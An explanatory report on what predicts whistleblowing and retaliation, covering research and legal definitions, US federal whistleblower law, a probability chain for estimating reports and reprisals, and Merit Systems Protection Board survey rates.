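# What predicts whistleblowing and retaliation in organizations

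## What counts as whistleblowing and retaliation

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing in an organization by someone who works or used to work there. Retaliation is harm done to that person because of the report. Scholars of management, psychology, law and accounting have written about both for about half a century, and over the same period governments have passed laws to encourage reports and protect the people who make them. The US Congress first gave federal employees specific protection in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 and strengthened it in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989.

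People who oversee organizations depend on insiders' reports of wrongdoing. For *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), the US Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that hears appeals from federal employees, questioned the inspectors general of 32 agencies, whose offices investigate those agencies from within. Most of the comments it received rated employees' disclosures as very important, and one office called them its main source of investigations. A regulator, an inspector or a company's directors may therefore want to estimate, before anything has come to light, how likely a workplace's insiders are to report a serious wrong and what would happen to those who did. Both estimates depend on who counts as an insider, what counts as a report and what counts as punishment.

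### Who is a whistleblower

Most researchers start from a definition of whistleblowing that goes back to Near and Miceli's *Organizational dissidence* (1985). Under this definition, current or former members of an organization blow the whistle when they disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" that their employer controls to people or bodies who "may be able to effect action". *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (2021), a systematic review of research on people's intention to report, calls this definition widely used and accepted.

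Under this definition, the practice need not be illegal, so a chemist who thinks her company's legal product is dangerous can blow the whistle on it. She need not be right either, because the process starts with an insider's belief that there is evidence of wrongdoing. A clerk who reports a neighbor's tax fraud is not a whistleblower, because his employer has no control over the neighbor. An engineer who tells only her husband or a colleague with no more power than she has is not a whistleblower either, but she becomes one if she tells her manager, even if the matter stays inside the company. Telling a newspaper also counts, because publicity can force action.

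The main dispute over the definition is whether it should include outsiders. *Social Media as a Form of Virtual Whistleblowing* (2020) criticizes it as too narrow because customers, suppliers, consultants and outside auditors also see wrongdoing, and gives the example of Indonesian shoppers who report food fraud to the authorities online. *Whistleblowing in financial practice* (2026) relays a related criticism, that the definition assumes an employment relationship. The critics have a point if the aim is a general theory of how misconduct comes to light, but the narrower definition works better for predicting what insiders will do, because an employee who reports may risk a career while a customer who complains risks little. Contractors fall in between. One who works on site and needs the organization's goodwill for the next contract faces much the same choice as an employee, so it makes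 sense to count that person as a member.

Definitions also differ on motive. Some, including ones quoted in *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, require that the disclosure be voluntary and serve the public interest. Near and Miceli's definition requires neither. This suits a regulator, who can act on a true report even if the employee made it out of resentment.

### Kinds of report and kinds of retaliation

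An internal report goes to someone within the organization, such as a supervisor, a compliance office or a hotline. An external report goes to a body outside it, such as a regulator, a legislature or a newspaper. People often use the word "whistleblower" only for those who report externally, but the research definition covers both. Some recipients are hard to classify. An inspector general, for example, belongs to the agency he or she investigates but has considerable independence from its managers, so researchers should state whether their estimates count reports to such an office as internal or external.

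A report may also be anonymous (the recipient does not know who sent it), confidential (the recipient knows the name but withholds it) or open. For retaliation, what the recipient knows matters less than what the reporter's colleagues and bosses know. A reporter is identified if others in the organization know who made the report. The writer of an anonymous letter can be identified within a day if only three people had seen the document it describes. One inspector general told the Merit Systems Protection Board that wrongdoers can often use circumstantial evidence to work out who reported them. Another suggested that employees include their own names in a list of possible witnesses sent with an anonymous tip, so that any information later traced to them would seem to have come from answering investigators' questions. A different office advised against anonymity where only a handful of people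 know the facts, or where the employee has already complained to management. In those cases, being on record as the source makes it easier to prove that a later punishment was retaliation.

Retaliation can be formal, meaning a decision the organization makes as an employer, such as dismissal, demotion or a bad appraisal. It can also be informal, such as shunning, harassment or a manager no longer answering the employee. Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013), in *Encouraging employees to report unethical conduct internally*, point out that either form can come from supervisors who want to suppress bad news or from coworkers who see reporting as disloyal to the group. Some cases are hard to classify as formal or informal. In one federal case, an employee received a letter of admonishment for contacting an inspector general, but the agency kept the letter out of his official file.

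### The chain from seeing to punishment

*Organizational dissidence* treats whistleblowing as a process, made up of decisions by members and reactions by those in authority. *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare* (2026) likewise describes several stages, from a suspicion or an observation through long deliberation to an internal channel and, where that seems to have failed, to outside authorities or the press. For the purpose of an estimate the process breaks down into six links:

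1. An insider sees the conduct or obtains direct evidence of it.
2. The insider recognizes it as wrong.
3. The insider decides to report it.
4. The insider picks a recipient.
5. Others in the organization learn, or fail to learn, who the source was.
6. Someone punishes the source, or nobody does.

The probability that an insider goes all the way, reporting to a given recipient and suffering for it, is a product:

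P(sees) × P(recognizes | sees) × P(reports | recognizes) × P(this recipient | reports) × P(identified | this recipient) × P(punished | identified)

The upright bar means "given that". Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, the share of people at the previous step who also reach this one. For example, P(punished | identified) is the share of identified reporters who suffer retaliation, not the share of all reporters or all staff.

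Each factor is conditional on everything earlier in the chain, since an employee known to have gone to a newspaper may fare worse than one known to have gone to her manager. An estimator therefore calculates the last three factors separately for each likely recipient and adds up the results. The steps are also related to one another. Mayer and colleagues name fear of retaliation as one of the main reasons for silence, so the retaliation people expect affects whether they report. Multiplying the factors is still valid as long as each one comes from people in comparable circumstances.

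The rate of perceived reprisal depends on which group is counted, and the different rates are easy to confuse. In the board's 2010 survey of federal employees, 11 percent had seen wrongdoing in the past year, and 65 percent of those had told someone. Of those who told someone, 43 percent said others had identified them, and 36 percent of that identified group perceived a reprisal or a threat of one. That is about 15 percent of everyone who told someone, if no unidentified reporters perceived reprisal, and about 1 percent of the workforce. The 1 percent figure agrees with the roughly 400 people, out of more than 40,000 respondents, who described such treatment.

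Survey questions often combine steps that an estimator would want to separate, such as seeing wrongdoing and recognizing it. The board asked employees whether they had personally observed, or obtained direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activities. A purchasing officer who watched a crooked contract go through and thought it normal would answer no. A reporting rate based on this question therefore describes only people who judged the conduct to be wrong, and applying it to everyone who witnessed such conduct would predict too many reports. The board's list of recipients creates a similar problem at the reporting step, because it includes relatives, friends and coworkers, and telling them is not whistleblowing in Near and Miceli's sense.

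The chain is a simplification in other ways too. People can go through it more than once. An employee whose manager ignores her may then write to a regulator, and the chance of that second report is conditional on the first having failed. Organizations can also punish someone who never reported anything. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010) describes a Farm Credit Administration employee who circulated a study that contradicted the chairman's public position. The employee may not have meant it as a disclosure, but the chairman saw it as a threat and soon afterwards said that the employee should be fired.

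A regulator also cares more about whether anyone will report than about whether a particular insider will. If each of *n* insiders has the same probability *p* of reporting to the regulator, and they decide independently, the probability of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With twenty insiders at 5 percent each, that is 64 percent. But colleagues share the same boss and hear the same explanations, and some keep quiet because they believe somebody else has already reported. If all twenty would make the same decision, the probability stays at 5 percent. The true probability is somewhere between the two, and how closely the insiders' decisions are linked can matter more than any refinement of *p*.

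### Why legal meanings are narrower

Statutes define whistleblowing and retaliation more narrowly than employees do. The US Congress was trying to balance the public's interest in exposing fraud and danger against agencies' need to manage their staff, and did not want to protect every quarrel with a manager. *The Whistleblower Protection Act* (2007), an overview by the Congressional Research Service, summarizes the federal test as a "personnel action" taken "because of" a "protected disclosure" by a "covered employee". Each of those conditions excludes some people who would call themselves whistleblowers.

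To be protected under Section 2302 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, a disclosure must fit one of five categories: a violation of a law, rule or regulation; abuse of authority; gross mismanagement; gross waste of public money; or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. According to the Merit Systems Protection Board, mismanagement is "gross" only if it puts the agency's mission at serious risk and reasonable people could not debate the point. Managers who declined to investigate large-scale thefts at a commissary met that standard. An engineer who objected to the abolition of several posts, including his own, had not disclosed gross mismanagement. A danger counts for less if harm would follow only under "speculative or improbable conditions", or only in the distant future. A safety engineer who fears an unlikely catastrophe some years away thus easily fits the researchers'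 definition but may well fall outside the statute's danger category, though the disclosure could still qualify if the hazard breaks a specific rule.

The law is more lenient about proof. The employee need not be right, as long as a disinterested observer with the same facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion. An employee who reported a training trip as wasteful could claim protection even though the inspector general later found a good reason for the trip that the employee had no way of knowing.

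Legal protection also depends on who receives the information. In a 2011 board case, a physician had sent patients' records to members of Congress and to others outside government to expose what he saw as poor care for veterans. The law protected only what he sent to Congress. The law also does not protect employees who publicly disclose information that an executive order requires them to keep secret, but they may take it to an inspector general or to the Special Counsel, whose office investigates reprisals against federal staff.

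"Personnel action" covers appointments, promotions, discipline, transfers, appraisals, pay and any other significant change in duties or working conditions. The list includes orders to undergo psychiatric testing because managers used them to shift attention from the accusation to the accuser's sanity. It does not include coldness from coworkers, although shunning was the form of reprisal that employees named most often in 2010. That year the board noted that it could not review the loss of a security clearance, even when the employee's job required one. To prove that an action was taken "because of" a disclosure, the employee must show that the disclosure contributed to it. The employee still loses if the agency proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

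The definition of "covered employee" is now changing fastest. Section 2302 has long excluded the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency, along with posts excepted from the competitive civil service because they involve policy-making. In February 2026 the Trump administration issued a final rule that creates a new class of "policy-influencing" posts, an estimated 50,000 of them. People in these posts lose the right to appeal a dismissal to the board, and their agencies, instead of the Special Counsel, investigate alleged retaliation, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). In June an order moved about 8,000 posts into the new class, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*. Opponents are challenging the rule in court, and Justice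 Connection (2026) describes the brief it filed against the rule in *OPM’s Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees’ Constitutional Rights*.

Legal protection for employees has also expanded. In 2010, an employee who reported wrongdoing only to the wrongdoer had no protection. Under the current text, a report can still qualify if the employee made it to a supervisor or a participant in the wrongdoing, whatever the employee's motive. People whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing can claim protection for reports they make as part of their normal duties, if they show that the action against them was a reprisal.

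The everyday meanings suit each link of the chain, because insiders speak up about what they think is wrong and stay silent for fear of being shunned as well as fired. The legal meanings matter for whether a punished reporter could win redress. The Merit Systems Protection Board thought it impractical to teach survey respondents the statutory terms, and it gave the gap between the everyday and legal meanings as one possible explanation for how many of them perceived reprisal. The 36 percent who perceived it therefore include some people with no legal case, for instance because the worst that happened to them was that people stopped speaking to them.

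## Choosing evidence that predicts behavior

The hardest step in the chain to estimate is the one from recognizing a wrong to reporting it. Ideally, researchers would watch many employees discover real wrongdoing and count how many reported it. They rarely can, because managers seldom want a study of misconduct in their own firm and people who have reported are hard to find. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, mentions two researchers who needed four years to find and contact 127 whistleblowers.

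Most studies therefore measure intention (what people say they would do) instead of action (what observers did). An observer is an employee who has seen wrongdoing or has direct evidence of it, whether or not he or she reports it. Of the 217 studies in *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, 54 percent presented a hypothetical scenario, 32 percent asked for general views on reporting and 14 percent asked about past events. The reviewers were looking for work on intention, so these shares probably exaggerate the imbalance. But when Bjørkelo and Bye searched in 2012 for publications that cited a well-known meta-analysis, they also found more studies of intention (15) than of actual reporting (eight), and none that linked the two (*On the Appropriatness of Research Design*).

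### Four kinds of evidence

In a scenario study, researchers describe wrongdoing and ask people whether they would report it. In one study, Israeli officers read that a superior had falsified an engine's running time during drills. Scenarios let researchers isolate the effect of a single factor. For example, they can tell a random half of the readers that reports are anonymous and the other half that they are not, so any systematic difference in the answers comes from anonymity. But the answers are guesses by people with nothing at stake. They are also hard to compare across studies, because some researchers ask whether readers would report, others ask how hard they would try, and others ask what a third person would do.

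Surveys of observers, like the Merit Systems Protection Board's, ask employees what wrongdoing they have seen and what they did about it. They count silent observers as well as reporters, so researchers can calculate a reporting rate, the share of observers who report. These surveys depend on memory and candor, and they miss anyone who has left the organization. Some researchers instead show employees a definition of whistleblowing and ask whether it describes them. One such definition, which Bjørkelo and Bye quote, leaves out anonymous reports and reports for personal gain. Someone who answers no may have kept silent or may never have seen wrongdoing, so researchers must also ask what employees saw before they can calculate a reporting rate.

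In some laboratory studies, researchers stage misconduct and directly observe who reports it and who stays silent. But these studies are small, and the participants are typically students who will probably never deal with the wrongdoer again.

Records of actual cases, such as court files, press reports and the logs of reporting systems, can show what happened over several years, including what became of the reporter. They cannot show how many people kept quiet. *Predicting Whistleblowing Intention* (Odri, Volarov and colleagues, 2025) cites a global average of 3.49 reports per 100 employees. A company with far fewer reports might have little wrongdoing or a frightened staff, and the number alone cannot show which.

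### The 2005 meta-analysis

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of earlier studies. It covers 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people in all. Each sample supplied about seven correlations on average, so the 193 are not independent pieces of evidence.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things vary together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. For a yes-or-no outcome such as reporting, *r* is easier to interpret when converted into percentages. Suppose half of all observers are satisfied with their jobs and the other half are dissatisfied, and that 50 percent of all observers report. A correlation of 0.19 between being satisfied and reporting then means that 59.5 percent of satisfied observers report, compared with 40.5 percent of dissatisfied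 ones. A correlation of 0.05 means 52.5 percent compared with 47.5 percent. If only 10 percent of all observers report, a correlation of 0.19 means about 16 percent compared with 4 percent. A correlation that looks small can therefore matter a good deal when reporting is rare, and converting it into a prediction requires knowing the overall reporting rate.

Bjørkelo and Bye relay several of the meta-analysis's results for intention and action:

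| Predictor | Relation to intention | Relation to action |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | *r* = −0.01 | *r* = 0.19 |
| Threat of retaliation | Negative | None found |
| Higher job level | Positive | Positive |
| Climate that supports reporting | Positive | Positive |

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that, overall, characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with the intention to blow the whistle than with actually doing so. Intention and action correlated at only 0.05, though that figure comes from just two studies. The most useful predictors of retaliation described the context rather than the individual, which is a reason to examine the workplace before the reporter's character when estimating who will face retaliation.

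Predictors of whistleblowing track intention better than behavior, possibly because real situations involve more influences. Someone reading a scenario has little to go on except her values and attitudes. An employee who finds a suspicious invoice also has a boss, a mortgage and incomplete evidence, and each of these can weaken the link between her attitudes and what she does.

Differences in method probably also help explain why predictors correlate more weakly with actual reporting than with intentions. A yes-or-no record of action carries less information than a five-point scale, which tends to lower correlations. The timing of measurement matters more. Scenario studies usually set or measure the predictors before participants answer, while field studies have measured them after the observer has already reported or kept silent. Bjørkelo and Bye give the example of a 1984 study by Miceli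 and Near, which the meta-analysis included. Employees rated how likely they would be to suffer retaliation if they reported, and then answered questions about wrongdoing they had seen in the past year. Those who had reported externally expected the most retaliation, followed by silent observers, internal reporters and people who had seen nothing. External reporters may have been braver, or they may have expected retaliation because they had already experienced it. The data cannot distinguish these explanations, so the lack of a relation between threat and action is weak evidence that fear does not matter.

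The correlation of 0.05 has the same weakness. One of the two studies behind it asked fast-food workers whether they would report colleagues who took or gave away french fries, and whether they had reported any in the past year. The correlation was 0.18, but the study compared present intentions with past acts, and reporting may itself change what people intend. Bjørkelo and Bye point to a scenario study of bank employees in which those who had blown the whistle before were somewhat less willing to do it again (*r* = −0.20). They found no study that measured intentions first and reporting afterwards. The low correlation therefore does not prove that intentions are useless for predicting reporting, but it does not justify using them as a predictor either.

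### Predicted and actual behavior in the laboratory

*To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) compared predicted and actual behavior in the same setting. At the VU University in Amsterdam, a stern experimenter told students about a sensory deprivation study in which earlier participants had panicked and some had hallucinated. He had refused to stop when two of them asked. Now he wanted to repeat the study on students, and he asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the harm. A university committee was still deciding whether to approve the study. Participants could report the research to the committee anonymously, using forms and a mailbox in the next room.

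The researchers described this situation in detail to 138 other students and asked what they would do and what the average student would do. The experiment itself included 149 students, after the researchers dropped 11 who had become suspicious.

| | Predicted for self | Predicted for average student | Actual behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message and did not report | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
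| Refused but did not report | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported to the committee | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Students overestimated their own reporting about sevenfold and other people's reporting fourfold. Asking employees what their colleagues would do may therefore reduce the overestimate without eliminating it.

The 9.4 percent is a poor starting estimate of the reporting rate in a workplace. It represents only 14 people, and sampling error alone puts the plausible range at roughly 6 to 15 percent. The participants had minutes to decide, and some may have trusted the committee to stop the study without their help. But they faced no loss of income and could report anonymously, which should have made it easier than reporting an employer. Part of the gap between predicted and actual reporting may also come from participants not noticing that they could report. The students who made predictions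 had the situation laid out for them, while the participants had to realize that the forms offered a way to act. Bocchiaro and colleagues suspected that some who refused to write the message never considered that they could do more.

Nine of the 14 people who reported had first written the message as instructed, so an employer who watched only for open refusal would have missed most of them.

The researchers also compared the three groups on six standard personality traits and found no significant differences. They warned that they would need more than 250 participants to detect such differences reliably, so personality may still have an effect. The gap between 64.5 and 9.4 percent, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

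### Intention and action among employees

Oelrich tested the same gap among employees. In 2017 he surveyed 1,416 people in China, Germany and Russia who worked for private companies with at least 100 staff. He asked whether they had ever suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Those who had were asked whether they reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to report it. He removed incomplete answers, which left 233 people who had faced a real decision and 935 who had faced an imagined one.

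To put both groups on one scale, Oelrich scored a real report as 5 and real silence as 1. Real decisions averaged 2.70, which implies that about 42 percent of those with a real suspicion reported it, though the question did not specify to whom. Imagined decisions averaged 3.35, just above "undecided", so these employees were much less confident that they would report than the Amsterdam students were. The gap is in the same direction as in the laboratory result, but the two averages were calculated too differently to measure its size.

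Oelrich found that fear of retaliation lowered reporting in both the real and imagined groups, while compliance measures (a compliance officer, a code of conduct, training and likely sanctions) raised it. In his linear model, a one-point rise in fear went with a fall in reporting of 0.32 in the real group and 0.08 in the imagined group. A one-point rise in compliance measures went with increases of 0.59 and 0.30, respectively. He concluded that intention studies can identify the right factors but may underestimate their strength.

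The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Real answers were scored only as 1 or 5, so they are more spread out than the imagined answers, which by itself enlarges their coefficients. Dividing each coefficient by the spread of the scores in its group gives about −0.16 for real answers and −0.07 for imagined ones on fear, and about 0.30 and 0.26 on compliance measures. The difference for compliance nearly disappears, and the difference for fear shrinks from fourfold to a little over twofold. When Oelrich compared the two groups in a separate model, the difference remained significant for fear but was borderline for compliance. When he kept only the people who gave the most extreme imagined answers, the difference for fear was no longer significant either.

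Even so, fear had a sizable association with real decisions. In the model designed for yes-or-no outcomes, each extra point of fear was associated with about a third lower odds of reporting, equivalent to a drop in probability from 42 percent to about 33 percent. But Oelrich's fear scale combined three worries: negative consequences at work, a superficial investigation, and a leak of the reporter's identity. Worry about a superficial investigation concerns perceived efficacy (whether a report will get the wrong stopped), not punishment, so an estimate that uses this figure to adjust for fear should not also adjust fully for efficacy.

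Oelrich also shows that a difference in sample size can look like a difference between intention and action. Age predicted intention but not action, even though the coefficients were close (0.10 and 0.07). The group with real decisions was about a quarter the size of the other, which made a modest effect much harder to detect.

### Errors that recur

Students are cheap to recruit, but most have no career in the organization they are judging. Their answers cannot show the effects of rank or length of service, and they can only guess at the fear of losing a livelihood. The Amsterdam experiment has the same flaw. It measured the gap among students under pressure from an experimenter, so only the direction of the gap, not its size, generalizes to employees with any confidence.

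A second error is to measure cause and effect in one questionnaire. Odri and colleagues asked 220 people in Serbia, many recruited through social media links, about their fear of retaliation, their commitment to their employer and their willingness to report. People who feared retaliation more were less willing to report internally and more willing to report externally. Fear may drive people to outside bodies, or people who already distrust their employer may both expect punishment and prefer a regulator, in which case reducing fear would change little. Odri and colleagues caution that the influence could run in the opposite direction or come from something they did not measure. This design generally produces correlations that are too strong, because a respondent's mood affects every answer.

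People also explain their choices afterwards. Participants in Amsterdam who obeyed said they did what the experimenter expected, and those who defied him said they felt responsible. Responsibility may have caused the defiance, or each group may have found a reason to fit what it had just done. Oelrich's respondents recalled how afraid they had been, perhaps years earlier. If silent observers remember more fear because it excuses their silence, his coefficient for fear in real decisions is too large. Retrospective studies of reporters also tend to make their motives look purer and their decisions more deliberate than they were.

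Case lists overrepresent the worst outcomes. Odri and colleagues cite a study of US companies with financial fraud between 1996 and 2004, in which named whistleblowers reported retaliation in 82 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent among identified reporters in the 2010 federal survey. The groups differ in several ways, but selection probably accounts for some of the gap. Researchers can find a firing through lawsuits and newspaper articles, but there is little record when a manager thanks an employee and fixes the problem. Samples of self-identified whistleblowers have the same problem. Surveys of current staff underrepresent the worst outcomes, because the people who suffered most may no longer work there.

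Reviews can repeat these errors. Of the twelve studies on gender in *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, five found women more willing to report and seven found men more willing. This count gives a small student sample the same weight as a large survey. The review also cites Bocchiaro and colleagues as evidence that stronger religious faith raises the intention to report. Their Amsterdam experiment found only a trend for faith, and the trend was in behavior, not intention.

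### A rule for ranking sources

For a reporting rate, an estimator should rank sources in this order:

1. Surveys of observers in a similar organization, with a stated recipient and a recent period.
2. Surveys of observers in less similar organizations.
3. Laboratory studies with a real wrong, as a check on whether the survey figure is plausible.
4. Scenario studies, as a rough ceiling, since intention exceeded action in both direct comparisons.

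This list excludes records of actual cases because they omit people who saw wrongdoing but did not report it. The records still show which channels people used and what kinds of retaliation are possible.

Sources rank differently when the goal is to estimate the effect of a predictor, such as fear or anonymity. The best studies are those in which something other than the insider's own choice determined the predictor before the decision, and researchers then recorded what the insider did. Few studies meet both conditions. If a scenario experiment and a survey of observers agree on the direction of an effect, someone estimating it can accept that direction and take the size from the survey, with a wide margin for faulty memory. If only scenario experiments exist, the direction is worth using, but the size is little better than a guess. If the only support is a correlation between two answers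 on the same questionnaire, it is safer not to adjust the starting rate.

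## Setting a starting rate for reporting

The starting rate is the reporting rate in the group most like the case, before any adjustment for what makes the case unusual. For an American workplace, the obvious source is the surveys of federal employees that the Merit Systems Protection Board has run since 1980. The board drew large random samples, but it changed its questions over time, and the reporting rate changed with them.

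### The federal surveys

The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing and the Federal Employee* (1981) reports the first round of the board's survey. In December 1980 the board sent questionnaires to the homes of about 13,000 randomly chosen employees in 15 departments and agencies, and about 8,600 replied. The board listed ten kinds of illegal or wasteful activity, such as stealing federal funds or buying unnecessary goods, and asked whether employees had personally observed or obtained direct evidence of any of them in the past 12 months. About 45 percent said they had. The board then asked those employees whether they had reported the most serious case, or the one that had affected them most, to any individual or group, and 30 percent said they had.

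Even that 30 percent is a high estimate. Of the people who reported, 28 percent did so as a routine part of their job, as an auditor would, and about 5 percent told only a coworker. Without those two groups, fewer than one in five observers went to a responsible official on their own initiative.

In 1983 the Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed 7,563 employees across the whole executive branch. This time it asked a single yes-or-no question about "illegal or wasteful activities" and showed the list of examples only to those who answered yes. The board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) compares the two rounds. In the 14 agencies that took part both times, the share who had seen wrongdoing fell from 45 to 25 percent, while the reporting rate did not change. The board's researchers thought the new wording probably had some influence but doubted that it explained the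 whole drop in observed wrongdoing.

The reporting rate among observers rose to 50 percent in 1992, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993). The board suggested that the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 might have helped, along with agency programs that invited employees to point out problems. But the survey question had also changed. The old question asked observers whether they had reported the activity, yes or no, while the new one gave them a list of possible recipients and told them to mark all that applied. An employee who had mentioned a wasteful contract to her boss in passing might well answer no to the old question but mark "immediate supervisor" on the new one. Because the law and the question both changed between the two surveys, the data cannot show how much of the rise came from each.

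The 50 percent figure excludes observers who told only relatives, friends or coworkers. Including them raises it to 62 percent, or 60 percent in the board's later tables. The 2010 round kept the 1992 wording almost unchanged, and 65 percent of observers told someone.

| Round | Employees sampled | Response rate | Saw wrongdoing in past year | Share of observers who told anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
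| 1980 | About 13,000, in 15 agencies | 66% | 45% | 30% |
| 1983 | 7,563 | 65% | 23% | 30% |
| 1992 | 20,851 | 64% | 18% | 60–62% |
| 2010 | 71,970, in 24 agencies | 58% | 11% | 65% |

With the same question, then, the rate moved by a few points in 18 years. Across the change of question it doubled in nine.

The later survey rounds do not provide a reporting rate. The 2021 round sampled just over 100,000 employees, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *2021 Merit Principles Survey Methodology and Materials*, but the items proposed in the Board's *2021 Merit Principles Survey* do not cover whether employees had seen wrongdoing and reported it. They cover instead whether an official had retaliated against someone for a disclosure. The Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) puts the share of employees who had seen or experienced such retaliation at 8.1 percent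 in 2010, 14.3 percent in 2016 and 6.5 percent in 2021. These figures cannot be turned into a reporting rate or a reporter's risk of punishment, because they are shares of all employees, most of whom had nothing to report, and several employees may have seen the same case. Federal News Network's *Employees tell MSPB they've seen or experienced more discrimination, whistleblower retaliation* gives 6.2 percent for 2016, which appears to be the rise since 2010 in percentage points and not the level.

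### The 2010 figures for 1,000 employees

Take a federal workforce of 1,000 that matches the 2010 averages. In a year, about 111 of them see wrongdoing and 889 do not. Of the 111, about 39 tell no one (35.0 percent) and 72 tell somebody. How many of the 72 count as having reported depends on the definition:

| What counts as a report | People, out of 111 observers | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
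| Telling anyone at all | 72 | 65% |
| Telling anyone except relatives, friends and coworkers | About 58 | About 52% |
| Telling the immediate supervisor | 37 | 33.4% |
| Telling the agency's inspector general | 6 | 5.1% |
| Telling a body outside the agency | 2 to 7 | 1.8–6.2% |
| Telling Congress | 2 | 1.8% |
| Telling the news media | Fewer than 1 | 0.6% |

The 52 percent is an estimate, because the board's 2010 tables do not separate people who told only relatives, friends or coworkers. In 1992, 50 of every 62 observers who told anyone had told someone outside those groups. Applying that proportion to the 65 percent who told anyone in 2010 gives about 52 percent. Using the 1992 proportion seems safe enough, because the shares who told a supervisor or a higher-level supervisor barely changed between the two surveys.

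The outside bodies on the list were the Office of Special Counsel, the Government Accountability Office (which audits agencies for Congress), law enforcement, Congress, the news media and advocacy groups. Their percentages add up to 6.2, but an observer could tick several, so the share who ticked at least one is between 1.8 percent (the figure for Congress, the largest of the six) and 6.2 percent. Another 8.8 percent ticked "other", and some of them may also have reported to an outside body.

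Nearly two-thirds of observers report if telling a friend counts, and about half do if it doesn't. Some of that half reported because their jobs required it. If these role-prescribed reports made up the same share as in 1980, removing them would leave about 40 people, a little over a third of observers. This estimate is rough because the 1980 share was already 30 years old in 2010.

The figures for rare recipients are also imprecise. About 4,700 people in the 2010 sample had seen wrongdoing, so 0.6 percent is fewer than 30 people. Sampling error alone allows a true figure anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8 percent, and weighting the sample widens that range. In addition, 42 percent of the employees surveyed never answered the questionnaire. If employees who had reported something were more likely to reply than those who had kept quiet, every rate in the table is too high.

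About 38.9 percent of observers (roughly 43 of the 111) said the most serious problem they had seen was waste caused by a badly managed program, while only 4.6 percent (about five) named a danger to public health or safety. The 65 percent rate of telling someone therefore reflects responses to waste much more than responses to danger.

### Why other surveys give other rates

Any of three differences between the surveys could explain why Oelrich's 42 percent is lower than the American 65 percent, so the gap may not reflect a difference between countries or between business and government. Oelrich asked about suspicions of economic crime from any year, while the board asked only about the past year, and most of its observers had seen waste. Unlike the board, he also didn't offer a checklist that included friends and coworkers. Once friends and coworkers are excluded, the board's figure is not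 far from 42 percent.

Three other bodies of research often supply starting rates, and they differ in the same ways. *Whistling While They Work*, a study of Australian public servants that A. J. Brown led in the 2000s, covered two years instead of one, and its list of wrongs included workplace grievances such as bullying and favoritism. Roughly seven in ten respondents had seen something on the list, several times the federal share. Brown's team separated people who reported as part of their job, and people with a purely personal complaint, from the rest. The study therefore yields several reporting rates, and anyone using one as a starting rate needs to know which one it is.

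Norwegian surveys have tended to find that around half of those who observe misconduct report it, and sometimes well over half, usually to someone inside the organization. Norwegian law gives employees a right to report and requires employers to have procedures for it, so a high internal rate there is weak evidence about workplaces that lack both. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's Global Business Ethics Survey, which covers employees of businesses and other organizations, has put the American rate above six in ten. Its definition of misconduct includes abusive behavior and lying to employees, which people commonly raise with a manager. All these figures are approximate, and anyone using one as a starting rate should check the specific survey round and record the question's wording with the number.

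### Choosing the comparison group

It makes sense to match first on the features that change the rate most. In the federal data, the recipient matters far more than anything else. The rate is 65 percent when telling anyone counts as reporting and 0.6 percent when only telling the press counts, about a hundredfold difference. The form of the question comes next and can change the rate by something like a factor of two. Differences between workplaces are of similar size. In 1980, the share of observers who reported ranged from 22 percent in one agency to 51 percent in another, though the top figure could be off by ten points either way because each agency had so few observers.

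Differences between groups of employees are about as large. In 1983, 18 percent of observers in their twenties had reported, compared with 40 percent of those in their fifties, and 34 percent of men had reported, compared with 22 percent of women. In 1980, about 25 percent of observers in the lowest eight pay grades had reported, compared with 39 percent in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career managers. These gaps overlap, since older employees tend to hold higher posts, and the board did not separate them. An estimator should therefore correct only for the gap that is most marked in the workplace, rather than multiply all three.

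The closest comparison group is the one asked about the same recipient, a similar wrong and a similar period, even if it works in another country. A federal survey of waste in civilian agencies is therefore a better basis for predicting complaints to a city auditor than a survey from the same city that asked only whether employees had "spoken up". Some groups are missing from the surveys. For instance, the 1992 sample left out the FBI, so it provides no direct evidence about staff there.

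Comparing the estimated number of reports with an existing count often reveals a wrong starting rate. Suppose a state health department has 400 staff, and its auditor takes complaints much as a federal inspector general does. At the 2010 rates, about 44 employees see wrongdoing in a year and about two of them tell the auditor. One year with no complaints would be weak evidence against these rates, because it would happen by chance about one year in ten. Five such years in a row would happen less than once in 10,000 times if employees decided independently, so either the staff see far less wrongdoing than federal employees or they are far less willing to go to the auditor. Twenty complaints a year would be equally clear evidence that they see far more wrongdoing or are far more willing to go to the auditor.

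Reporting rates are comparable only if they count the same thing. Odri and colleagues cite an average of 3.49 reports per 100 employees, or about 35 per 1,000, which is six times the rate the federal survey implies for inspectors general. Both figures could be right. Company reporting systems log every report, including several from one person, whereas the board asked each observer about a single matter, and an inspector general is only one of many places a federal employee can report.

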